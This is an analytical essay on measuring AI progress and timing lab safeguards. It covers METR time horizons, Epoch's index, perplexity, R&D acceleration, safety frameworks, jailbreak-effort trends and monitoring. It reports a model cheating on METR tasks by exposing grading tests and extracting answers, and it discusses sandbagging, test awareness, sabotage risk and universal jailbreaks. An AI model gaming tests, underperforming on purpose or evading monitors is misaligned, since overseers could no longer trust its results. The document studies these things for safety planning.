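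The choice of tasks accounts for the rest. On the new suite, METR's estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent. Lower estimates for old models and higher ones for new models make the trend line steeper, even though the models themselves had not changed. METR thinks the new suite is better, but says it did not follow a rigid rule when choosing tasks and probably ended up with a slightly different mix of difficulty. The 89-day figure also comes from few models, and METR gives no confidence interval for it.

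Later accounts, including Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), usually give a doubling time of four months, close to the 131 days for models since 2023. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) gives 3.6 months for the update METR published on 20 November 2026, or roughly tenfold growth a year. The slowdown predicted in the forum post had not appeared by then.

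METR's estimate of how fast time horizons grow is more robust than its estimates of the horizons. METR treats its figure for how long each task takes a human as exact, though some tasks had only a few successful human attempts and others had none. When ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for that uncertainty in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the difference between one person and another would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. If every human time is too long by the same factor, the trend line moves up without changing slope. The slope would change if METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people, which the author couldn't test.

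METR's curve assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes a person makes it harder for a model by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and refitted the results of 26 models on 228 tasks. He found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time and then climbs steadily. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

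The best models crossed that easy stretch between GPT-4 in early 2023 and the end of 2024, so some of the apparent speed-up may be an effect of the scale, but not all of it can be. On the new suite, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) had a horizon of 60 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) had one of 320 minutes. Both are past the easy stretch, and the gain between them still amounts to a doubling every 3.7 months. Taking into account only the confidence interval for Opus 4.5, the doubling time could be between about two and a half and six months.

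### Running out of hard tasks

To place a model on the scale, METR needs some tasks the model can do and some it can't. By early 2026, it was running short of tasks that models couldn't do. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) reported an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, and concluded that nobody could tell whether the latest acceleration was real or a statistical accident. METR had also timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the human times for the rest.

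The time-horizon measure stopped being useful with GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR tested in June. METR (2026) detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had run on the same software. In one task the model hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the tests that METR would use to grade it, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. Counting such attempts as failures lowers the estimated horizon, and counting them as successes raises it. METR's estimates were about 11 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. It considered none of them reliable, and did not think the model was far ahead of its rivals. Only 5 of the 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more, so 270 hours is far longer than nearly every task in the suite.

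METR responded by making its task suite harder. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the update of 20 November, which has much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. Faisal reports that GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks with a checkable answer that take a person about a working week. Models did worse on the judgement tasks. According to Newsroom America, when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, and models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

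Success on the suite also overstates what a model does at work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives the share of real research tasks that its coding agents complete on their own. From March to October 2026, that share rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's kind of curve to the two figures for each month puts the 50 per cent horizon at about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. Two hours is a small fraction of a working week, but the increase implies a doubling time of around five months, not much longer than METR's.

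This is a rough calculation from two data points a month, and OpenAI's staff may have given the agents different work as they improved. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reads the company data more pessimistically, focusing on the 80 per cent horizon, which grew far more slowly at OpenAI from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. He seems right that a benchmark horizon is a poor guide to how long a job one can delegate without supervision. But the OpenAI figures do not show that progress on real work is slow.

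### One score from many benchmarks

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, takes another route. Its Capabilities Index combines many existing benchmarks into one number for each model, using a method that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply scores on that benchmark respond to capability. Epoch fits all of these numbers at once. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared, provided that other models link their tests together, and when a benchmark becomes too easy a harder one can take over without breaking the series.

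The points have no meaning outside the scale, but equal steps on it are comparable. If a gain in C raises a model's score on a benchmark from 20 to 50 per cent, a second gain of the same size would raise it to 80. Because C and benchmark scores are related in this way, the index can rise in a straight line while the time horizon grows exponentially.

Scores on Epoch's index have risen at a fairly steady rate. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, Epoch estimates the rise at 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index gives 16.4 points a year since August 2025. The 17 per cent difference could reflect a slight acceleration, or only different tests and a shorter period.

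Combining the benchmarks reduces the effect of any one test's quirks, but not of a flaw they share. Most of them consist of self-contained problems with checkable answers, which are also the easiest to train on, so the index may rise faster than the models' usefulness. The index also hides uneven progress, because a model that improves a lot at hacking but not at anything else can gain the same few points as one that improves slightly at everything, though only the first may need new safeguards immediately.

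### How well a model predicts text

Both of these measures test a finished model. Pachocki's November essay for OpenAI gives a series that goes back to pretraining and measures perplexity. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. To measure how well it predicts, researchers take text that they kept out of the training data and look at the probability p that the model gave to each token that actually came next. Over N tokens,

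log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

and perplexity is e raised to that power. A perplexity of 2 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens. Pachocki reports log-perplexities. The other columns here follow if he uses natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token |
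|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| The model that began solving open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects further new abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | 50% |

Changes in perplexity look small compared with the difference between a chatbot and a system that does original mathematics. One reason Pachocki values the measure is that OpenAI has tracked it throughout, while benchmarks stop being useful within a few years. He would base his proposed limits partly on perplexity.

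He also lists perplexity's weaknesses. It does not correspond to any task people care about. It misses gains from outside pretraining, most importantly from models that reason in writing before they answer. It also has a floor, because some of any text is impossible to predict, and nobody knows where that floor is. If it were 0.6 for OpenAI's test set, the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 would have removed about a fifth of the avoidable error, while an equal step from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of what remained. The curve could therefore flatten while the models' abilities were growing faster than before.

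OpenAI's own perplexity figures show how much the measure can miss. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that perplexity differs little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Over most of the same period, METR's time horizon rose from about 4 minutes to several hours. Perplexity began improving again only with GPT-5.3, so a regulator who watched nothing else would have concluded that OpenAI had nearly stopped making progress in the meantime.

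Comparing labs is also difficult, as Pachocki acknowledges. The test text is OpenAI's internal code, which its competitors don't have, and labs train on different data and split text into tokens differently. If a new method splits the same code into 10 per cent fewer tokens, the model's total uncertainty is spread over fewer tokens, so its log-perplexity rises by 11 per cent. GPT-4's score would rise from 0.91 to 1.01, worse than GPT-3.5's, with no loss of ability. OpenAI changed its method between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for this. If it doesn't, the flat stretch could hide some progress. He also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI concedes that it has little test text.

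Labs could avoid the token problem by averaging over characters instead, but they would still have to agree on a text that none of them had trained on. Until they do, the series is most useful for comparing successive OpenAI models.

### How much of the research AI does

Another kind of measure tracks whether AI is speeding up its own development. In September 2026, Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index, which gives the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. That share rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

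Claude's share of the work does not directly measure how much faster research goes. If Claude did 26 per cent of the work in no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. The true figure could be higher, since Claude also assists with work it does not lead, or lower, if Claude leads extra experiments that nobody would otherwise have bothered to run. METR's Thomas Kwa derives a limit on the speedup from the kind of bottleneck Narayanan described, work that people still have to do. If half of a project is coding and the other half still needs people, even instant coding can only double the pace.

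Anthropic has a threshold for the pace of progress, the point at which AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that by then Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. In its August risk report, the company said it did not believe it had reached that point. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier version of this kind of argument in May, judging that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The February report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and overlooked the possibility that research could speed up a great deal before AI automated all of it.

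Anthropic then let METR examine its internal data for 11 weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) contradicts the company's August position. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, its models had improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's overall judgement that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR also said that the public version of the August report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

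METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the change. It attributed about 80 per cent of the present acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, mostly as an assistant to researchers. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from this that the use of AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast.

The 80 per cent is the weakest number here. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. METR admits that much of the hidden evidence has more than one plausible reading. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists further doubts that METR raised about its own estimate. The index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real gain. Growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have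 been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. In informal polls, employees with access to the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR gave this very little weight, and if it were true of research as a whole, progress should have sped up by far more than a factor of two.

Tests of AI working alone show more modest gains. METR used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under 2, and METR estimated, very uncertainly, that each further 1 per cent cost them about $2,500 in labour. Six AI models then tried to improve an already highly tuned version, with up to $10,000 a run. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the two best, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, gained about 1 and 1.5 per cent. On small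 budgets the best models gained more per dollar than people, but above about $3,300 people did better. The labs behind these two models have since released stronger ones.

OpenAI's figures are consistent with this. Its agents now do 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher each day, up from half a day. Its researchers still say that the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra came mostly from people, although some who work on pretraining describe developing ideas jointly with an agent. Agents' work has grown elevenfold, but the company's version of the Epoch index has so far risen only slightly faster, if at all. Some of the effect may come later, since research done this autumn will go into models that OpenAI has yet to train.

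AI progress can speed up without the speed-up sustaining itself. It sustains itself only if each improvement in AI produces another at least as large, even as easy ideas run out. Cunningham and co-authors estimate that the feedback is not yet strong enough for that. Their estimate is compatible with METR's finding, because AI can double the speed of research without speeding it up further, and one year of faster growth is not enough to tell whether the rate will keep rising.

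### When the measures disagree

Doubling the rate of progress on the Epoch scale halves the doubling time of METR's time horizon. If the whole frontier had sped up as much as METR says Anthropic has, the time horizon should by now be doubling about every two months and Epoch's index should be rising by nearly 30 points a year, but neither is increasing that fast.

Unreleased models could explain this, because METR's horizons and Epoch's index cover models that the public can use. Anthropic finished training three stronger internal models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Excluding the newest unreleased results lowers the estimated acceleration from 1.9 times to 1.7. But Anthropic could also have sped up by catching up with and overtaking its competitors, which would not make the frontier as a whole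 advance faster. Or its version of the index may favour the skills it trains for. Once Anthropic releases those models, METR and Epoch can test them independently, and a real acceleration should show up in both series.

The best-supported claim so far is that, on well-specified software tasks, the length of job that the best public models can do has been doubling every three to five months since 2024. Different ways of handling the times humans took hardly change that rate, and OpenAI's data on its own work are roughly consistent with it. The claim that a model can do a week's work is much less certain, because it depends on who METR timed, how it scored cheating and whether a program can check the job's answer. The claim that progress has recently doubled in speed rests on one company and one outside review, and most of the evidence is not public.

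The models' poor judgement is more reassuring about some dangers than others. An exploit either works or it doesn't, and all these measures show fast growth on tasks of that kind, so a model that cannot design a good experiment may still break into a browser. Fully automated AI research would need the judgement that models lacked on METR's newest tasks. A lab worried about hacking should therefore plan around the steep benchmark trends. A lab watching for runaway self-improvement would learn more from whether METR's staff ever find an AI-designed evaluation worth using.

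## Forecasting when a model will need stronger safeguards

A lab that needs a year to build a safeguard has to start a year before a model becomes dangerous enough to require it. To do that it needs a forecast, which it can make in five steps:

1. Choose the dangerous ability, for example breaking into well-protected computer systems without human help.
2. Find a test on which models improve noticeably before they acquire that ability.
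3. Estimate the score at which the danger begins (the capability threshold), and set a warning level below it.
4. Extrapolate recent scores to estimate when a model will reach the threshold.
5. Count back from that date by the safeguard lead time.

If the best model now scores h, the threshold is H, scores double every d months and the safeguard takes L months to build, the lab has to start within

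d × log₂(H/h) − L months.

In May 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of 3.1 hours at an 80 per cent success rate. Suppose, for illustration, that models become dangerous at 40 hours, a person's working week. That is about 13 times as long, or 3.7 doublings. If the horizon doubles every four months, models would reach 40 hours in about 15 months, in August 2027. If it doubles every seven months, they would take about 26 months, until July 2028. To have a safeguard ready in time, a lab that needs 12 months to build it would have to start by about August 2026 in the first case and July 2027 in the second.

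The choice of success rate can matter as much as the doubling time. In METR's first estimates, Claude Opus 4.5's 50 per cent horizon was nearly 11 times as long as its 80 per cent horizon. If later models kept that ratio and the horizon doubled every four months, their 50 per cent horizon would reach 40 hours about 14 months before their 80 per cent horizon did. If a lab timed its safeguard to the 80 per cent horizon, an attacker who can tolerate failing half the time would have a useful model while the lab was still building the safeguard.

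A lab sees a score only when it runs the test, so the warning level has to allow for the time until the next test as well as the time needed to build the safeguards. If the lab tests every i months, the highest warning level that still gives enough notice is H / 2^((L + i)/d). For the 40-hour threshold and a 12-month lead time, the highest warning levels are as follows.

| Time between tests | Warning level if the horizon doubles every 4 months | Warning level if it doubles every 7 months |
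|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 5.0 hours | 12.2 hours |
| 3 months | 3.0 hours | 9.1 hours |
| 6 months | 1.8 hours | 6.7 hours |

A lab that tested every three months and expected four-month doublings would have had to sound the alarm when Claude Mythos Preview reached 3.1 hours, even though the threshold was still 13 times higher. Many people at the lab would probably have called that premature.

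### Warning levels in the labs' frameworks

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (8 July 2026 version) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which also covers Google DeepMind's models, are newer. All three describe some form of early warning, but they differ in how much they specify in advance.

| Lab | Source of the warning | When the next assessment is due |
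|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A preset score on automated tests, the "indicative threshold" | Before any deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold its existing safeguards do not cover, including powerful agents for internal use only |
| Anthropic | The judgement of its experts, with no specific tests fixed in advance | A Risk Report every 3 to 6 months, with extra analyses for significantly more capable or riskier models |
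| Google | An "alert threshold" for each critical level | Before the first outside release of a new frontier model, and before later versions if they have changed enough to undermine the earlier assessment |

Google comes closest to following the five steps. When Google DeepMind (2024) introduced its framework, it promised to test models often enough to have warning before one reached a critical level. Google now sets its alert thresholds to flag models that might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. If progress speeds up, Google may test more often or move the alert thresholds.

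Read literally, though, this definition accounts for the wait until the next assessment but not the time needed to build a safeguard. In the example, with tests every six months and four-month doublings, an alert threshold of 14 hours would satisfy the definition, but a lab that also wanted 12 months for building would need a threshold of 1.8 hours. Google plans to apply some safeguards before a model reaches a critical level, but says it may wait until that point to choose the specific ones. It can also respond to an alert by changing the alert threshold if its experts judge that the model is still far from the critical level. That is reasonable when the original threshold was too cautious, but outsiders would find it hard to tell whether Google changed it for that reason or to avoid acting on the alert.

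OpenAI's indicative thresholds give less notice, because a model that reaches one may already have the dangerous ability. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can then order a "deep dive" with human experts or outside laboratories. Under a separate rule, OpenAI starts work on safeguards earlier, once a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, even without a formal decision. The framework gives no number for "likely". It also provides for testing partway through development if OpenAI's forecasts suggest a model could be dangerous before release.

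For AI self-improvement, OpenAI uses its High threshold as a warning for the Critical one. A model reaches High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. By then, the company expects to have made significant progress on the safeguards it will need at Critical. One sign of Critical is a research agent better than human scientists. The other is a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI rightly calls the second sign a lagging indicator, since models would have been improving at five times the 2024 rate for months before it appeared.

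Anthropic once required a numerical safety margin but has since dropped it. Its first policy, from 2023, required tests every three months and a margin wide enough to cover a sixfold increase in the scale of training. A year later, Anthropic reported that its latest tests had finished three days late and that those in one domain had not been designed to establish the margin. Its methods could not predict such a margin with confidence. It lengthened the interval between tests to six months so that staff would not have to rush. The present policy describes the dangerous abilities in words, and Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which tests it will use to decide whether a model has them.

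Of the three, only Anthropic follows a regular schedule. If capability doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 1.7 to 2.8 between Risk Reports. To cover surprises, Anthropic must publish an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of deciding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of serious misalignment or automated research. Because the 30 days start from that decision, recognising a risk late also delays the deadline.

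It can be hard to tell whether a company has crossed even a numerical threshold. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of AI progress, measured against the fastest rate the company has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. If ordinary progress multiplies the effective scale of training (computing power times the efficiency of the methods) by 9 in a year, doubling the rate would multiply it by 81, because the gains compound. The confidence interval of METR's October estimate for Anthropic includes a doubling, so if METR's baseline is close to the one in the policy, the data cannot show whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

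### Why the test may not track the danger

A lab can extrapolate a test score correctly and still misjudge the danger, because the test doesn't measure danger directly. METR's software tasks leave out the defenders who would notice and respond to an attack on a company's network. In biology, OpenAI tests whether a model can supply sensitive information about each stage of making a weapon, from the first idea to release, and whether it can use tools such as those for ordering materials online. A novice with all of this would still need hands-on laboratory skill.

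OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains that a model's failure on some tests can help rule out that it has reached a threshold, but passing them doesn't necessarily mean that it has. Once models pass, the lab has to turn to slower evidence, such as experiments in which people try to do real laboratory work with the model's help. The lab needs to plan those experiments before the quick tests stop being useful, and running them uses up part of the lead time.

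Tests can also make a model look weaker than it is. In its 2024 review, Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques that an attacker would use, such as letting the model reason in writing or taking the best of several attempts. OpenAI treats any single test result as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people keep finding ways to get better results from a model after its release. Google makes an exception for AI research, where it treats its own experience of using the model as good evidence because it does not expect outsiders to try much harder than Google does to speed up AI development.

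A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's framework would then require either a testing method that overcomes it or a cautious upper estimate of what the model can do. Pachocki wrote for OpenAI in November that he expects models to become more aware of when people are testing or training them, and the main current methods of checking their alignment to get worse. This makes forecasting harder, since test scores could level off either because models had stopped improving or because they had learned to recognise the test.

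Sudden gains are hard to forecast even when the test is sound. In 2024 Anthropic thought it could manage without exact predictions because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but it warned that this might change. OpenAI's experience with mathematics suggests that progress can be abrupt, since one upgrade led to a run of solved open problems. A lab that extrapolated from its earlier models' record on those problems would have forecast very little progress.

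### OpenAI's ratings under uncertainty

OpenAI has had to rate several models before its tests were conclusive. In June 2025 it announced that its models were approaching the High threshold in biology and described the safeguards it was preparing. The following month, as a precaution, it treated ChatGPT agent, which could carry out tasks with a computer, as High in biology. In February 2026 it took the same precaution in cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. According to the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI has treated models as being over a threshold when it could not rule out that they had reached it, even without direct evidence that they had.

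OpenAI used the same approach at the next level, Critical. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, it announced that it "cannot rule out" Critical capabilities in Astra, then an unreleased model. Staff had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of test results and expert opinion. OpenAI tightened its controls on the model while testing continued. On 1 September, with more evidence, it rated Astra Critical.

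OpenAI seems to have used a precautionary rule well in the 25 days between the two announcements. It acted on the weaker evidence, and the stronger evidence then supported its decision. Its forecasting record is less impressive. It went from its first High rating in cybersecurity to its first Critical one in under seven months, and it had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model in the same year, only High. If safeguards for a Critical model take 12 months to build, OpenAI would have had to start in September 2025, five months before it rated any model High in cybersecurity, so waiting for that rating would have been too late.

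OpenAI's 2025 framework did not specify the safeguards that a Critical model would need, and the company expected to update it before any model reached that level. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 18 August that the rewrite was under way. OpenAI already had Astra by then. It had said 11 days earlier that it could not rule out a Critical rating, and it gave Astra that rating two weeks later.

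### Acting early on weak evidence

Whether precaution is worth its price depends on how likely it is that the model really has the ability. Call that probability p. Let C be the cost of the stronger safeguards over some period, and D the expected damage from going without them if the model does have the ability. The lab should act when

p × D > C, or p > C/D.

Suppose the safeguards cost $200 million over six months, in computing power and lost sales, and that leaving a dangerous model without them adds a 1 per cent chance of a $200 billion disaster. The expected loss, D, is then $2 billion, and the lab should act once it thinks there is more than a 10 per cent chance that the model has the dangerous ability. If the added chance of disaster is only 0.1 per cent, D falls to $200 million, and the safeguards cost as much as they save even when the lab is certain the model has the ability. These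 numbers are invented, and a lab's real estimates would not be much better founded. Still, for harms as large as those OpenAI's framework covers, a small added risk justifies acting well before there is proof.

However, the lab bears most of C, while other people bear most of D. A lab that counted only its own losses would therefore wait too long to strengthen its safeguards, which is one reason to have written rules about warning levels.

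Acting early has drawbacks that the formula leaves out. Filters that block attackers also block some legitimate work by biologists and security researchers. Staff who respond to several false alarms may take the next one less seriously. A rule that triggers when a lab cannot rule out a danger will also trigger more often as the lab's tests become less informative, whether or not its models have become more dangerous. Anthropic faced this problem in February 2026. It decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but acknowledged that ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work, similar to the analysis that crossing the threshold would have required.

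When the evidence of danger is weak, it seems sensible for a lab to start designing a safeguard but wait for better evidence before imposing it on users, because analysis and preparation are less disruptive than restricting a product. If the alarm turns out to be false, the lab can save the work for the next model. If the lab delays this work and the danger is real, it can't recall stolen weights or undo an attack.

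Precautionary ratings make it harder to learn from experience. OpenAI's announcements show when the company could no longer rule out High capability in biology, but not when its models acquired that capability or whether ChatGPT agent had it. Labs could later revisit each precautionary rating and publish the results of further tests, so that outsiders could judge how much warning the rating had given.

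### The labs' dates for larger duties

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Under its framework, a model that can fully automate AI research is Critical in self-improvement, the level at which the duty to halt development applies. The planned system might fall short of that level, for example if people still choose the projects and check the results. But it would be close enough that OpenAI ought to plan for the duty to apply as soon as the system is ready. If safeguards for a Critical model need a 12-month lead time, work on them would have to start by March 2027.

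A target is weaker evidence than a forecast because companies also set targets to motivate staff and attract investors, and they often miss them. It would still be odd for a lab to organise its research around a date and leave that date out of its safety planning.

Pachocki reverses the usual procedure by forecasting new abilities at a log-perplexity of 0.68 to 0.70 without naming a danger. The upper end of that range is closer to the model that solved open mathematics problems than GPT-4 was to GPT-3.5. Without knowing which ability to expect, a lab cannot design a specific test or filter and can only prepare general safeguards, such as containment, monitoring and a small first group of users. Pachocki wants developers to agree on how to evaluate such models, and to try to break the safety arguments for them, before anyone uses them.

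He does not say when OpenAI will reach that range. The only date he gives is for pretraining research, where he thinks a rush of fundamental advances could "conceivably" come as soon as 2027. He is describing something a lab should be ready for, and "conceivably" suggests that he does not consider it the most likely outcome. Outsiders would also struggle to check the forecast. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which draws on TechCrunch's reporting, third parties cannot verify the perplexity figures.

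Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects larger duties on a similar timescale. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that if the established relationship between computing power and capability holds for another year or two, the result will probably be "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thinks that serious biological risks may soon follow the cyber risks that Claude Mythos Preview made clear, and that risks from models acting on their own may come soon after. The order matters to a lab as much as the date, because a lab that accepts it would already be moving people from cyber safeguards to biological ones.

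Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute in April and May 2026 gave a median date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), assuming that it arrives this century, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records at prediction, gave 2047. These dates are about two decades later than the ones the labs mention.

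Part of the gap comes from the definition. The panel had to imagine AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. A model could automate most AI research, or break into most networks, long before it could match top family lawyers and head teachers. The panel's median is therefore a poor guide to when a given safeguard will be needed. A lab with a 12-month lead time needs to know the chance that a particular ability will arrive within about a year. Someone whose median for AGI is 2050 could still think that chance substantial. The panel's dates are a reason to doubt claims that AI will soon do every job, but a weaker reason to delay work on monitoring.

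### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasters have often underestimated progress on tests. In 2021 the researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best score that models would reach within a year on MATH, a set of competition maths problems. They expected about 13 per cent, but the best score was about 50 per cent. The Forecasting Research Institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had fitted a trend to the length of hacking tasks that models could complete, and by May 2026 the newest models were above that trend.

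Forecasts of broader milestones have more often been too early. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over most AI research during 2027. When they checked their predictions for 2025, they found that progress on the quantities they could measure had been roughly two thirds as fast as they forecast. At that rate, something they expected in two years would take about three. As of late July 2026, the median forecast on the site Metaculus for the first general AI system was October 2032, later than it had been in early 2025.

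Forecasting errors seem to depend on what people were predicting. People underestimated how quickly scores on well-defined problems would rise, and they expected AI to take over whole kinds of work too soon. A few well-known cases cannot establish a rule, and the check on *AI 2027* came before the faster progress that METR found at Anthropic in 2026. Still, hacking tasks are mostly well defined, so a lab should expect its models to reach its cyber thresholds earlier than forecast. Fully automated research is more like the milestones that missed their predicted dates, so a lab has better grounds for thinking it may have more time there than its own announcements suggest.

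Errors of this size can determine whether a safeguard is ready in time. If the 15-month forecast in the worked example could be wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, models would reach the threshold in 10 to 23 months. For a safeguard that takes 12 months to build, a lab would need to have started two months ago to be ready in the earliest case. If it starts today and models reach the threshold at the latest date, it will finish the safeguard about 11 months before it is needed.

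## Checking whether safeguards keep up

A lab can start work on a safeguard in time and still build one that protects nobody. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei wrote that whether someone can use an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its developers' safeguards "and how they test them". *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) quotes him and describes months of concern about a widening gap between what models can do and how well people can control them.

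Nobody can measure that gap as a whole, but outsiders can check how much work it takes to get harmful help from a model, how often a monitor detects misbehaviour, whether models behave the same way outside tests, and whether the tests are still hard enough to be informative. The evidence is mixed. The best-defended models have become much harder to misuse, but GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than earlier OpenAI models.

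### How much work it takes to misuse a model

Labs train models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters that block harmful answers. A jailbreak is an input that gets a harmful answer anyway, and a universal jailbreak works for many kinds of harmful request. Specialists at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) work with the companies to look for jailbreaks, and record how long the search takes. According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, they had found a universal jailbreak for every system they had tested. Since every tested system has failed, the useful measure of its safeguards is how many hours experts need to break them.

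The trend comes from two leading systems, released six months apart, which the experts attacked with requests about biological misuse. They got past the earlier one's safeguards in 10 minutes, using a weakness that was already public. The later one took more than 7 hours and a new jailbreak, about 40 times the effort. At a steady rate, the effort needed would double about every five weeks. By comparison, UK AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling about every eight months. A safeguard can therefore improve much faster than capability, at least for a while.

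Two tests are weak evidence of a trend, though. UK AISI does not name the systems, so they may come from two companies, one more careful than the other, rather than from two generations at the same lab. Seven hours is also only one working day for an expert. A novice would probably need far longer, but a government or a criminal group can hire experts. UK AISI measured only whether the model complied, not whether its answers were accurate or whether a novice could have used them.

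Protection outside biology is much weaker. Davies (2025) of UK AISI reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that getting help with biological misuse took 5 hours of effort, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. Models whose weights anyone can download were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Users of downloadable models can cheaply train away the refusals and switch off the filters, and the developer can't fix a copy already on someone else's computer.

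UK AISI also checked whether more capable models are naturally harder to attack. It compared models' scores on a benchmark of difficult science questions with how well they resisted attacks in a public competition, and found almost no relationship (R² = 0.097, meaning that capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation in resistance). A more capable model can even be easier to attack if its abilities exceed those of the model that filters its answers. The amount of work the company had put into its defences mattered most. This is encouraging for a lab willing to fund that work, but the lab can't expect its next model to be better protected just because it is more capable.

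Expert hours may not remain a good measure of how strong safeguards are. In February 2026, UK AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. When a program does the searching, the difficulty of an attack depends on computing power and on how many attempts an attacker can make before the company closes the account. A lab that still reports only expert hours could show steady improvement while attacks become easier.

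### What a monitor can see

Filters do little against a model that misbehaves on its own, so labs also use monitors, which are usually other AI models. A monitor reads the watched model's actions, its written reasoning (the "chain of thought"), or both, and raises an alarm if it detects misbehavior. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra on 3 September, acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol.

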